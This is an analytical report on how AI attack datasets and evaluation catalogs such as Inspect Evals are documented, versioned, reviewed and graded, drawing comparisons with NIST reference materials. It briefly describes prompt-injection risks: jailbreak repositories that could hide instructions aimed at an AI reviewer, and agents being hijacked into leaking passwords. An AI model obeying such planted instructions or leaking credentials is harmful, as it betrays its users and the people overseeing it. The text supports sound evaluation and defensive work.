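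Even a DOI doesn't ensure that a dataset's citation credits the right people. In *Change authors of citation with DOI*, a dataset owner complained that the citation generated with a DOI named only one author. Hugging Face has since let maintainers edit the author list.

### Complete records and correct ones

James Zou of Stanford and coauthors analyzed 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face and found that more popular datasets tended to have more complete cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had cards with every section suggested by the Hugging Face community filled in. This figure is a poor guide to a new attack dataset with a few dozen downloads. It also doesn't measure whether the makers were right about the license or the origin of the data.

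Metrologists have the same problem with checklists. Kok (2023), in *Case studies for the MATHMET Quality Management System at VSL*, tried out a set of quality forms at the Dutch national metrology institute. The form for data had about 40 questions and covered many aspects that a dataset's makers might forget, but Kok wanted more guidance on assessing whether the numbers were correct.

Kok also applied a checklist for written guidelines to an 84-page guide to calculating uncertainty. The guide had no version number and no statement about independent review, although some of its authors had helped create the checklist. Kok points out that its mathematics may still be impeccable. Such a checklist is quick to use and gives some indication of how carefully the authors worked, but users still have to read the guide itself, just as they have to read a dataset's prompts even when its card is complete.

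Software can check some fields, but mostly for form. Hugging Face shows a warning on SORRY-Bench's page because the makers chose a task category, "text2text-generation", that isn't on its official list. The mistake is harmless, and the category may have been valid when they chose it. The same software cannot check whether "Impersonation" was a well-defined harm category.

### What Croissant requires

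Croissant, the machine-readable format that NeurIPS requires for new datasets, covers much of the same information. MLCommons (2026), which maintains Croissant, reports that 700,000 datasets have Croissant metadata. But a site can generate this metadata from an existing dataset card, so an error in the card can reappear in the metadata.

Version 1.1 of MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification*, released in January 2026, requires every dataset to have a name, description, license, creator, publication date, web address and description of its files. It recommends a version number but doesn't require one. File checksums are optional, though MLCommons strongly recommends them for datasets with versions. The suggested citation is also optional and can refer to either the dataset or a paper about it. The example in the specification cites a paper, so Croissant doesn't prevent the confusion over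 SORRY-Bench.

A checksum lets software verify that the downloaded file is the one the metadata describes. It can't detect a maintainer who changes the file and updates the checksum to match, so an evaluator should also record the checksum somewhere the maintainer can't edit. Checksums are also easy to enter incorrectly. In several of the specification's own examples, the SHA-256 field contains 32 characters instead of the 64 that a SHA-256 checksum has in hexadecimal. A real dataset with such an entry would fail the check even if its files were intact.

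For datasets that grow continuously, MLCommons recommends leaving out checksums for files that will change and advises against a new version number when the maintainers only add recent data. A collection that gained new jailbreak prompts every week could therefore keep the same version number all year, so its users would have to record a commit hash or keep their own copy.

Croissant 1.1 also provides a standard way to record provenance. Makers can state where a dataset, file or single record came from, what they did to it and who was responsible. MLCommons says this audit trail helps users verify data quality, and it can at least help them find the cause of an error. Makers can also encode restrictions on use so that software can check them.

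Makers can record more of their decisions in an optional extension for responsible AI. According to the Open Data Institute (ODI), it covers how they collected, processed and sampled the data, as well as the data's uses and limitations. Google Research's *Croissant* also lists data labeling. For an attack dataset, the extension would be a good place to name the harm policy and describe the reviewers.

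### The digital certificate for reference materials

Reference material producers are also developing a machine-readable format. *The Digital Reference Material Document* (Prellwitz, Koch and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft from BAM, Germany's federal institute for materials research and testing. Laboratories usually receive certificates as PDF files and type the values into their software by hand, which takes time and can introduce errors. The software could load the values, uncertainties and minimum sample size directly from the digital document.

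BAM has uploaded only several of these documents to its international database, which lists more than 2,000 materials. Dataset makers are therefore well ahead of chemists in making their records machine-readable. They are behind in what the records contain, because BAM started from the certificate requirements in ISO 33401:

| Certificate information | Croissant 1.1 | SORRY-Bench's card |
|---|---|---|
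| Producer | Creator required | Authors and a contact |
| Intended use | Optional extension | Testing refusals and jailbreaks |
| Traceability or origin | Provenance recommended | Ten older datasets named |
| Period of validity | Not required or recommended | Absent |
| Minimum sample size | Not required or recommended | Absent |
| Values with uncertainty | Not required or recommended | Absent |
| Commutability | Not required or recommended | Absent |
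| Approving officer | Not required or recommended | Absent |

Makers could add some of the missing information themselves, because Croissant lets them attach statistics to a dataset. For example, they could publish the share of wrong labels that reviewers found in a random sample, with its confidence interval. But users can't expect every valid Croissant file to include this.

The lack of a minimum sample size matters for SORRY-Bench because it invites users to select the categories that concern them, and each category has only ten basic prompts. If a model complies with two of the ten, its true compliance rate for similar prompts could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, even if the prompts are a random sample. NIST prevents a similar mistake by stating the minimum portion of material to use in its certificates.

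Prellwitz and colleagues also include digital signatures, which let a laboratory check who issued a document and whether anyone has altered it. Germany's accreditation body offers accredited organizations an electronic seal that also confirms their accreditation. Hugging Face supports signed commits, so the maker of an attack dataset can prove who made a change. But users can't learn from the signature whether that person is competent to label the prompts, because attack datasets have no accreditation system.

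## Inspect Evals: from trusted sources to an open register

Many evaluators find attack datasets through a catalog, so whoever runs the catalog has to decide how much to check before listing a dataset. Until May 2026, the maintainers of Inspect Evals reviewed the code of every submission and preferred well-known sources. Now they list evaluations that stay in their authors' own repositories, and they leave most judgments about quality to users.

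Inspect Evals is a collection of tests for Inspect AI, an open-source evaluation framework created by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a 2025 funding appeal, listed UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the evaluation group METR among the collection's users. The "Safeguards" category on the Inspect Evals front page has several attack datasets, including one with 500 adversarial prompts written by experts. Each entry is also a program that loads the prompts, sends them to a model and scores the responses, so a rule for admitting entries has to cover code as well as data.

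### Well-known sources first

Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* lists what the maintainers looked for. They preferred evaluations that were well established in research, clearly scoped, verifiable and hard enough to distinguish current models. They also expected a published result for at least one leading model, so they could compare their version with the original. They wanted evaluations to be "credibly sourced", meaning that they came from a major AI company, a credible academic group, a well-known safety organization or a similar source. They generally declined work that individuals had designed without outside publication or adoption, unless there was strong evidence that it was credible and useful.

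This preference saved a lot of work. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) explains that judging an evaluation's quality and credibility takes careful analysis and often expertise in its subject. Looking up who wrote it takes a minute. Reputation is also evidence of quality, since a well-known group has a name to protect and is more likely to respond when someone reports an error.

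But reputation is weak evidence of the prompts' quality. AdvBench came from a respected research team and is widely cited, yet its prompts are highly repetitive. Chu and colleagues found that benchmarks by prominent authors tend to get more citations, so the "well-established" and "credibly sourced" criteria partly overlap. Accreditation of reference material producers is also indirect evidence, but it requires an assessor to examine how the producer works, and a research group can become famous without any such examination.

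The comparison with published results was a better test, at least of the code. Abbas and colleagues describe running leading models on part of each evaluation and expecting scores within 5% of the original implementation's. Larger deviations were fairly common, because papers often leave out settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. A match suggests that the catalog's version is faithful to the original, but it can't reveal wrong labels in the original dataset, because a faithful version repeats them.

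The 5% tolerance is also ambiguous because it could be absolute or relative. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) recalculated GPT-4o's scores on BBEH, a reasoning test in the catalog. The model answered 21.5% of the questions correctly in the Inspect Evals version and 22.3% in the original paper. On the harmonic mean across tasks, the benchmark's prescribed score, the results were 7.9% and 6.0%, respectively. The gap is only 1.9 percentage points, but the Inspect Evals score is 31% higher than the original in relative terms.

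### The old checklist

By April 2026, Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* required new submissions to include a quality summary, a validity report, a trajectory analysis and an evaluation report. A human maintainer then read the code and could ask for fixes before accepting the submission. Because the maintainers recommended that contributors use AI agents to prepare the documents, much of the evidence came from the contributor's own agent.

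The validity report came closest to an inspection of the dataset's contents. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Validity Review* instructs an agent to collect the evaluation's factual claims, such as where its data came from, and check them against the code. The agent also considers whether the evaluation's name fits, whether success and failure are both possible for a model on each item, and whether the scorer measures the real outcome. A single serious false claim, such as an invented data source, should generally lead to the worst of four ratings.

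For attack datasets, the agent has to check whether anyone could verify that a model had fully complied. Suppose a prompt asks a model to reveal a password that the author never gave it. If the model makes one up, it has leaked nothing, but the judge may still count the attack as a success.

However, the instructions don't ask for an estimate of what share of the harm labels is wrong. With a large dataset, the agent reads only a representative subset and looks for problems such as placeholder text, missing fields and implausible scenarios.

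The trajectory analysis covered the step-by-step logs of test runs. According to Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, the default scans checked for network failures, correct answers in the wrong format, successes through unintended shortcuts, and refusals on ethical grounds. These scans suit capability tests, where a refusal can hide a model's abilities. In an attack dataset, a refusal is usually the desired response, so the dataset's author would have needed an additional scan for judge errors, such as refusals counted as successful attacks.

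For the evaluation report, contributors normally ran three models from at least two companies. They used the whole dataset or as much of it as $5 per model would buy, whichever was cheaper, with a minimum of 20 samples. Twenty samples are enough to catch a crash or a badly broken scorer, but too few for a close comparison. If a model's true score is 50%, the 95% margin of error with 20 samples is about ±22 percentage points, and a perfect copy of the original evaluation would score within 5 points of 50% only about half the time.

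### An audit of the reviewed collection

Qin and Tong examined a snapshot of 124 evaluations stored in the catalog's own repository. For each one, they looked for enough public evidence to reconstruct a published result, and they found it for 14. They classified 103 of the other 110 by the first thing missing. In 47 cases they couldn't tie the evidence to a particular source or version, in 35 they lacked outputs from different systems on the same items, and in 9 they lacked a usable record of the judge's decisions.

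Qin and Tong stress that a missing record doesn't make a benchmark defective. Many of these evaluations may run well today, but a new run is a new measurement and can't confirm an old one. The maintainers designed their review mainly to produce working code, so the low number isn't very surprising. Still, someone who sees a score in a reviewed catalog could easily assume that the evidence behind it is available.

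### Why the maintainers changed the rule

Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a set of examples and had more than 120 implementations two years later. Its *About the Register* describes two conflicts that got worse as the collection grew.

The first conflict was between reproducible results and ease of use. Users installed the evaluations as one package, so they all had to share software libraries. If one test needs version 3 of a library and another needs version 4, pinning both versions makes the package impossible to install, but leaving them unpinned means a library update can change the results. Arcadia Impact reported that evaluations had stopped working when a Hugging Face library moved to version 4.0.0, and that other changes could alter an evaluation without anyone noticing.

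Quality also conflicted with accessibility. Users wanted reliable evaluations, but thoroughly reviewing every submission discouraged contributors and took more time than the maintainers had. Arcadia Impact, which was running the project under a contract with UK AISI in September 2025, had asked for funding for three full-time staff and received enough for 1.2. It estimated that it would have about two thirds of the engineering time needed to answer contributors promptly.

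The review didn't fully satisfy users either. Arcadia Impact collected feedback from eight UK AISI and CAISI staff and heard that people were repeating quality checks because they didn't trust the implementations. The problems included crashes, poorly configured tools and faulty data. Eight people are a small sample, but they work for two of the catalog's most important users.

Since May 8, 2026, the maintainers have accepted no code for new evaluations. An author instead keeps the code in a public repository and registers a short file that points to one commit. Users download that commit and install it separately from other evaluations, which largely removes the library conflict. The quality conflict is harder to remove, and the maintainers reduced it mainly by no longer requiring a full quality review for entry.

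They compare the change with Helm charts, packages for installing software on computer clusters. The central collection of charts also grew too large to maintain, and the charts moved to separate repositories with a common index. The comparison works well for installation problems but less well for data quality, because a broken software package usually fails visibly, while a dataset with wrong labels runs normally and produces a plausible score.

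### What the register checks

As of June 2026, the Inspect Evals user guide describes five automated checks that run on every submission. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then reviews new entries and any change to an entry's code, tasks or description.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The submission adds at most ten entries | Anything about their quality |
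| Schema | Required fields are present and in the right format | Whether their contents are true |
| Public repository | Anyone can open the code on GitHub | Whether it will stay there |
| Commit | A full 40-character hash exists | Whether that version is any good |
| Duplicate names | No other entry has the same ID or task name | Whether the prompts are copies |
| Task function (Claude) | The named task exists in the code | Whether it works |
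| Runnability (Claude) | The code builds a task with a dataset and a scorer | Whether a full run finishes |
| Description (Claude) | The title and summary match the code | Whether the labels are correct |
| Security (Claude) | Claude found no forbidden behavior | Threats that Claude missed |

An author has to fix anything that fails the automated checks. Maintainers can waive Claude's objections, and an author who thinks Claude is wrong can appeal. Claude also warns about similar names or titles, but these warnings don't block an entry.

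Some of these checks are weaker than their names imply. The duplicate check compares names, so someone could register AdvBench's 520 prompts under a new title and pass. The runnability check only requires Claude to confirm that the code has the right parts.

The security check is probably the most valuable, because users run a stranger's code on their own computers. Claude looks for cryptocurrency mining, credential theft and unsafe ways of running model-written code. Attack datasets may be unusually hard for Claude to review, since their repositories are full of text meant to manipulate language models. A malicious author could hide instructions to Claude among the jailbreak prompts. Nothing suggests that anyone has tried this, but a human should probably read such repositories too.

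None of the checks tests whether the prompts have correct labels. The old guidelines on validity and scoring are still available, but authors don't have to follow them. The maintainers plan to show users how well each entry meets these standards, possibly as a checklist or a single score. A checklist would be better for attack datasets, because tidy code could raise a single score enough to hide bad labels.

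An entry can also include results, which receive even less scrutiny than the description. Authors choose their own metric names, such as "targeted_asr" for an attack success rate, but the name doesn't specify how the rate is calculated. Qin and Tong use AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents, to show the problem. The published calculation gave attack success rates of 20.8% for Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% for GPT-4o-mini. A different calculation from the same recorded attacks, which took into account how well the agents did their legitimate work, gave 32.0% and 19.7%. Qin and Tong consider the second calculation disputed, but it reverses the two models' order. Claude 3.5 had the lowest rate under both calculations.

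The results may also come from an earlier commit than the one in the register. The entry has a field for each, so a careful reader can notice the difference. But changing only the results doesn't trigger Claude's review, even though many readers will look at the score first.

### Three requirements or four

In June 2026, the maintainers' pages listed different requirements for an author's repository. The user guide and Inspect Evals' *Prepare Eval For Submission* both listed three: a standard installation file, Inspect AI as a declared dependency, and a marker that identifies each task. *About the Register* added a fourth, that authors pin external assets, meaning any files the code downloads when it runs.

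The fourth requirement matters a great deal for attack datasets, because their code is often on GitHub and their prompts on Hugging Face. The commit hash in the register pins only the code, so if that code downloads the latest version of the prompts, two users with the same hash can run different tests.

None of the listed checks covers external assets, so an author could probably ignore the fourth requirement and still get listed. Even in the reviewed collection, four packages each relied on at least one unpinned file, so Qin and Tong excluded them from their census. One of them, PIQA, pinned its Hugging Face data but downloaded two other files without fixing their versions.

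Inspect Evals gives users stricter advice than it applies to its own register. Its *Security Audit* explains how to decide whether an outside evaluation is safe to run. It rates a dataset without a fixed version as a medium risk, but also lists changeable sources among the findings that require a verdict of "Unsafe". The register could therefore include an attack dataset that the audit would rate "Unsafe". An automated search for unpinned downloads would catch many of these cases before they are listed.

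### Who may contribute now

The June pages also differed on how to submit an entry. The user guide told authors to open a pull request, which proposes a change to the project's files, while *About the Register* told them to open an issue, which is a public request to the maintainers.

This difference became more important when the maintainers restricted pull requests to pre-approved contributors. The rule was in place by the September 25 release, UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), and still applied in the November 23 release, UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). In the November release, the maintainers also invite people to add their evaluations to the register, but they don't explain how the two policies fit together. An unknown author probably has to open an issue and rely on an approved contributor to make the change. If approval depends partly on reputation, reputation still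 affects whose evaluations enter the register, though much less directly than before.

People who find a problem with an evaluation now have to raise an issue and upload logs that demonstrate the problem. This is sensible because the maintainers can see the prompt, the response and the score without repeating the run.

The project's maintainer has also changed. Jay Bailey, its head of technology and standards, said in an earlier forum comment that Arcadia Impact ran Inspect Evals for UK AISI. By September, Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, was maintaining it, and it was still doing so in November, although the package still names UK AISI as its author. Most of the responsibility for a registered evaluation, however, lies with whoever submitted it. According to the user guide, anyone who updates the commit in an entry vouches for the evaluation at that commit. NIST, by contrast, vouches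 for the values of its rice flour itself and monitors the material after selling it.

### One dataset under both rules

Suppose a freelance programmer with no publications writes 300 attack prompts. Of these, 240 are labeled as requests for help with invoice fraud, but 24 of those are ordinary bookkeeping questions. The other 60 tell an agent to reveal a stored password, but no password is stored.

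Before May 2026, the maintainers would probably have declined the dataset without reading the prompts, because its author was unknown and there was no published result to compare it with. If they had made an exception, the validity report should have revealed the missing passwords. The bookkeeping questions would have been easier to miss. A reviewer who read 20 random fraud prompts would have had about an 11% chance of seeing no bookkeeping questions, and even a reviewer who saw one might not have known how many there were.

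Under the register, the author puts the code on GitHub and submits a file that points to it. The file has the right fields, the commit exists, the name is new and the description matches the code. Claude might notice the missing passwords, but none of its listed checks requires it to look for them, so the dataset is likely to be accepted.

Suppose the author also reports a result for a model that refuses every real fraud request. The model answers the 24 bookkeeping questions and invents a password in 30 of the other cases. The judge counts 54 successes out of 300, so the entry's attack success rate is 18%, although no attack succeeded.

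A user later reports the errors, and the author removes the 84 faulty prompts. If the prompts are in the GitHub repository, people who follow the register will keep getting the old ones until somebody updates the commit in the register. If the code downloads the latest prompts from Hugging Face, everyone gets the corrected version immediately. Anyone who then repeats the test on the same model will get 0% instead of 18%, even though that commit hasn't changed.

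The old rule would probably have excluded this dataset, but for a reason unrelated to its faults, and it would also have excluded an excellent dataset by the same author. The register can admit both but gives users little help in telling them apart.

### Arguments for and against open listing

The maintainers argue that the register makes evaluations easier to share and maintain while keeping them in one searchable place. People can still find unlisted datasets on Hugging Face, where nobody has necessarily fixed a version or checked for malicious code. Even the register's limited checks are an improvement for these users.

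An open register may also produce a wider range of tests. Abbas and colleagues warned that a central repository could spread its errors across the field and lead everyone to use the same narrow set of evaluations. Attack datasets especially need new contributors, because some people who are good at finding jailbreaks have never published a paper.

But AI companies can train on a public evaluation, so Bailey suggests that authors ask themselves before release whether they would be happy with that. Training on attack prompts may teach a model to refuse more harmful requests, but it also contaminates the test.

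The main argument against open listing is that it transfers work from the maintainers to every user. If properly checking an attack dataset takes ten hours, 30 teams working separately would need 300 hours to do what one reviewer could do in ten, and most teams won't do the check. Laboratories buy reference materials largely to avoid this duplication.

Users are also especially likely to mistake a listing for an endorsement when the project is associated with a government institute. The maintainers' answer is to give users information about quality and let them decide. This could work well, but only if the information covers the prompts and is hard to miss. The project can start without reviewing every dataset. NIST publishes clearly labeled values that it hasn't certified, and the register could similarly put "Nobody outside the original team has checked these prompts" at the top of an entry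 until somebody does.

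## What evidence should admit an attack dataset

Before a catalog's maintainers can tell users how far to trust an attack dataset, they have to decide which evidence counts. Existing producers and catalogs have settled this in very different ways:

| Case | Who vouches for it | What they check | Stated uncertainty | How a version ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST rice flour | NIST | Differences between bottles, stability, the value itself | ±0.015 mg/kg for arsenic | Expiry date or revised certificate |
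| HG002 genome | NIST | Differences between vials, agreement between technologies | None for the variant list, but NIST marks trusted regions | New numbered version |
| AILuminate | MLCommons, "as is" | A sample of prompts, the evaluator's verdicts | Band for evaluator error | MLCommons deprecates it |
| AdvBench | Nobody since the 2023 paper | Whether models normally refuse the requests | None | It doesn't |
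| Hugging Face dataset | Its owner | Mostly the format of the record | None required | Owner changes or deletes it |
| Inspect Evals register | Whoever submits the entry | Code, format and security | None required | Somebody updates the commit |

The organizations that vouch for what they release also deliberately retire versions. A catalog that asks for a review date should therefore ask for a responsible person too, because the date is of little use if nobody is there to do the review.

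### How NIST marks software test cases

NIST has already tried something close to a graded catalog for software. *The Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD)* (Black, 2025) describes a collection of more than 450,000 programs with known flaws, which developers use to test tools that search code for bugs. Many of the flawed programs are paired with a corrected version, so testers can also count false alarms. JailbreakBench similarly pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones.

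Every SARD program has one of three statuses. A new program is a "candidate", meaning nobody has reviewed it thoroughly. An "accepted" program runs without unexpected errors, contains the flaw its documentation describes, and comes with its author's name, its purpose and the flaw's location. NIST marks a program "deprecated" when it proves unsuitable for new work, for example because somebody found a second, unintended flaw.

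NIST's *SARD Manual* states that an accepted program without a planted flaw has no weaknesses. Black claims only that it has no known weaknesses, which is safer because a reviewer can't prove that a program is free of flaws. The makers of an attack dataset should be as careful when they describe their labels.

NIST never changes or removes a program once it is in the collection. Deprecated programs keep their original identifiers, so anyone who looks up a citation to test case 1552 will get the same code. If SORRY-Bench worked this way, the 450-prompt version would still be available with a note explaining why new users should choose the 440-prompt one.

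Version numbers also show what kind of change occurred. NIST raises the first number when the code changes significantly, the second when important metadata such as the flaw's category changes, and the third for everything else. A maintainer adapting this scheme for attack datasets should treat relabeling as a major change, because a new harm label can change a model's success rate in a category even if no prompt changes.

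NIST originally planned to review every program thoroughly. Black reports that resources were scarce and that certifying a case was "rarely worth the effort". This is plausible, because even five minutes per program would take 37,500 hours, or almost 19 years of full-time work. Reviewing a catalog of attack datasets would take much less work, since a whole dataset can be graded from a random sample. But NIST's experience is still a good reason to leave most entries at the lowest grade and reserve labor-intensive checks for datasets that people use for important decisions.

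SARD also shows how hard it is to get realistic tests with known answers. Black wants realistic code, known bugs and a large, varied collection, and finds that each of the usual sources lacks one of these. Production software is realistic, but nobody knows all its bugs. Generated programs have known bugs but look unlike normal code, and public vulnerability reports supply too few bugs. A US intelligence research program tried to get all three by inserting flaws into real applications, which produced 7,770 test cases. The inserted code was unrelated to the rest of each application, so the flaws were not representative of real programmers' mistakes. Curators of attack datasets face a similar trade-off, because real chats contain few identified attacks, while generated prompts are plentiful but may be unlike real misuse.

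### BetterBench and other checklists

Checklists for AI benchmarks include many of the same requirements. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria for design, code, documentation and maintenance. They gave 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per criterion, and at least two of them had to agree on each benchmark's scores. Of the 24 benchmarks, 17 had no easy way to replicate the published results, and 14 reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of uncertainty.

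Acceptance at a peer-reviewed venue is one of the 46 criteria and has the same weight as commenting the code. This weight seems about right, since MMLU passed peer review at ICLR but got the lowest score of all, 5.5 out of 15. The science benchmark GPQA got 11.0. Reuel and colleagues criticize Inspect for offering both benchmarks, because users could assume their results are equally informative. A catalog could answer this criticism by showing a grade next to each entry.

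BetterBench would not work well as that grade, at least for attack datasets. Its checklist for developers has no item on the share of wrong labels. Reuel and colleagues also leave out construct validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to) because judging it would take experts in each subject. They describe how to retire a benchmark but don't score retirement, since the benchmarks they assessed were still in use.

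The averaging is a bigger problem for a catalog. Reuel and colleagues concede that developers could raise their scores by meeting the easy criteria first, and reply that the benchmark would still improve. That is a fair defense of a checklist meant to help developers, but a catalog that admitted datasets by average score could let in one with tidy code, excellent documentation and terrible labels. Requiring every item for a grade would be safer.

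Other checklists fill some of these gaps. Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations include analyzing errors, preparing for contamination and acknowledging the limits of reused datasets. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) recommends comparing the judge with people in a pilot test and using control submissions to check the scoring. The author of an attack dataset could do a simple version in an hour by giving the judge a few plain refusals and a few responses that clearly comply. If the judge gets any of these wrong, the author should fix it before paying people to label hundreds of harder responses.

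### What official guidance covers

Government guidance on benchmarks mostly leaves out attack datasets. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. The draft's voluntary practices cover choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The January draft appears to be the latest public version, and governments were still linking to it in July.

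In the draft, NIST focuses on what models can do, but notes that many of the practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. It recommends that evaluators qualify their claims, and it treats releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives a good reason to check labels first. The researchers tested whether AI agents could predict their own failures on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Some of the answer keys were wrong, so an agent could be confident, solve a task correctly and still look overconfident. When the researchers used only verified tasks, almost every agent's predictability score improved. They found that such errors distort some measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy, so even a small share of wrong labels may be harmful.

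The July document, *Best Practice*, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the network's first guidance on best practice. *Best Practice* does not cover red-team testing, including automated tests of whether a model refuses, nor does it cover building new evaluations or interpreting results.

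Even so, most of the advice on choosing a benchmark would work for attack datasets. The network tells evaluators to record what a benchmark claims to measure and how accurate that claim is. They should inspect items by hand where possible, look for variety, consider contamination and check that there are enough items for the intended comparison. They should also compare automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample.

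The network expects most evaluators to start by surveying public benchmarks, and names Inspect as one place to find them. It doesn't propose a shared record of checks, so an evaluator who follows this advice would pick a dataset from a catalog and then do all the checking alone, even if a dozen others had already done it.

In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI, with an emphasis on agents, and invited comments until December 18. Shared names for attacks would help curators compare entries in a catalog, but they wouldn't show whether a prompt is labeled correctly.

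### Three grades for a catalog

A catalog could give each attack dataset one of three grades. The following scheme is a proposal, modeled on NIST's graded values and SARD's statuses:

| Grade | Evidence required | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | Identity and contact, exact revision, origin, license, intended use, hazards of release | Looking for failures |
| Characterized | The above, plus audited labels, duplicates, ancestry, judge error and baseline runs | Comparing models or attacks in research |
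| Certified | The above, plus independent replication, an accountable producer and a review date | Decisions about releasing or buying a system |

The exact revision has to cover the prompts as well as the code, because the Inspect Evals register fixes only the code. The hazards should include personal data, working malicious code and text that could hijack an AI agent opening the file. A contact doesn't need to give a legal name, because some skilled jailbreakers work under pseudonyms, but a certified dataset needs a producer that users can hold responsible.

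No grade requires peer review. If referees checked 200 labels and published what they found, their work could count toward the label audit. An acceptance letter alone would not count, because it doesn't show which items, if any, the referees read.

The characterized grade has no pass mark, so a dataset with 10% wrong labels could get it if its entry reports that error rate. NIST likewise certifies the calcium value in rice flour even though that value has a large uncertainty. For a certified dataset, the producer should also set a limit on wrong labels before the audit, based on the intended use.

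A grade applies to one version. If the maker changes ten of 400 prompts, auditors could check only those ten and repeat the baseline runs, but the new version would stay at "listed" until they had done both. The maintainers could mark any version as deprecated, whatever its grade, but should keep it available where the license allows.

### A certificate for 400 prompts

Suppose a small nonprofit, Harbor Testing, has written 400 prompts that ask a chatbot for help with payment fraud. A catalog could summarize the evidence on one page, where everything except AdvBench is invented:

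| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset and grade | PayFraud-400, certified |
| Producer | Harbor Testing; approved by its data manager, who answers error reports |
| Intended use | Comparing how often chatbots help with payment fraud, in English, on one attempt |
| Exact revision | Version 1.0.0, prompts.csv, commit 3f9a1c7e5b2d8046f1e3a9c4d7b6508e2c1f4a93 |
| License | Free to copy and share with credit |
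| Label audit | No defects in 150 random prompts; reviewers caught 18 of 20 planted errors; upper limit 7 of 400 (1.8%) |
| Effective size | About 250 independent prompts, measured on the baseline model |
| Judge error | Catches 92% of successes (±3.8 points); wrongly counts 4.0% of failures (±2.2 points) |
| Baseline run | 38 of 400 counted as successes on a named open model |
| Replication | A second team counted 41 of 400 and found no defects in 60 prompts |
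| Ancestors | 372 new prompts; 28 reworded from AdvBench, marked row by row |
| Hazards of release | No real people, accounts or working malware |
| Review date | June 1, 2027 |
| Not claimed | Success rates for real fraudsters, agents, repeated attempts or other languages; that a low score makes a model safe |

The label audit uses the sampling limit for small datasets. If perfect reviewers found no defects in a random sample of 150, the limit would be 6 defective prompts among the 400. The reviewers caught 90% of the planted errors, so allowing for missed defects raises the limit to 7. The full record should also give the procedure that defines a defect.

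The 400 prompts have an effective sample size of 250 because they form 160 groups of two or three similar requests. With an average group size of 2.5 and a correlation of 0.4 within groups, the design effect is 1 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.6, and 400 / 1.6 = 250. At a success rate of 10%, this widens the margin of error from ±2.9 to ±3.7 points, so a two-point gap between models could easily be due to chance. Users who test another model should recalculate the correlation.

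Correcting for the judge's errors also lowers the baseline success rate from 9.5% to about 6%, so the raw figure overstates the share of real successes by about half.

The second team's 41 successes are close to the original 38, which suggests others can follow the procedure. But both teams used the same judge and policy, so comparing their results can't reveal an error in either. The second team should therefore draw its own random sample of prompts and have its own people label some of the responses.

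The "Not claimed" line may be the most useful one for a hurried reader. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading AI safety evaluations the way graduate students learn to read scientific papers, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurements support. To fill in this line, a producer must work out which claims the dataset's evidence supports before advertising it.

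### What an unknown author can supply

An author with no publications or institution could supply nearly everything up to the characterized grade. These are rough estimates for a dataset like PayFraud-400, assuming that two people each spend two minutes per prompt in the audit and three minutes per response when testing the judge:

| Evidence | Could an unknown author supply it? | Work |
|---|---|---|
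| Everything for "listed" | Yes | 4 hours |
| Label audit, with planted errors | Yes, with outside reviewers | 11 hours |
| Duplicates and ancestry | Yes | 5 hours |
| Judge error on 500 responses | Yes, with a second labeler | 50 hours |
| Baseline runs | Yes, on an open model | 5 hours |
| Independent replication | No, another team has to do it | 30 hours |
| Accountable producer and reviews | Only with a lasting host | 40 hours a year |

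The step from listed to characterized takes about 70 hours, or $2,800 at $40 an hour, plus a little computing. Most of the cost comes from testing the judge. If the labelers read 200 responses instead of 500, the total falls to about 40 hours, but the margin on the judge's false positive rate grows from ±2.2 to about ±3.5 points. This assumes the same 4% rate and 120 failed attacks among the 200 responses. The saving seems reasonable for a first release.

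Authors could avoid most of the expense by auditing one another's work. They might be lenient with each other, so the catalog's maintainers should assign the pairs and plant a few errors to see who catches them. The maintainers should also choose the random rows themselves, after the author has submitted a fixed commit. Otherwise an author could pick rows that look good, or quietly fix the sampled prompts and leave the rest unchanged.

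A small audit can expose a very bad dataset. Of the freelance programmer's 300 prompts, 84 were faulty. If competent reviewers read 20 of them chosen at random, the chance of seeing no faulty prompt would be well under 1%.

The certified grade is harder to reach without an institution, because a freelancer may lose interest or take a job elsewhere. A university group or nonprofit could adopt the dataset and become its producer. The original author should still get credit, but users would send error reports to the new producer.

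### Objections to the comparison with materials

Harm has no agreed unit, unlike arsenic, which a chemist can measure in milligrams. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes safety evaluations as measuring whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. People can often rank two responses on this basis, but they can't meaningfully add the harm from a phishing email to the harm from a bomb recipe.

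A certificate doesn't need such a total. Harbor Testing certifies counts, such as how many labels its reviewers confirmed, and doesn't include harm in its calculations. Some attacks also have outcomes that anyone can check. For example, a tester can plant a password in an agent's files and check whether the agent emails it to the attacker, without judging how harmful the email was.

Uplift studies come closer to measuring harm. Researchers test whether people do better at a task with an AI system than with, say, only an internet search. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until February 22 on a draft about such studies. ("SI" is NIST's abbreviation for super intelligence.) These studies need human participants, so no dataset maker could run one for every prompt.

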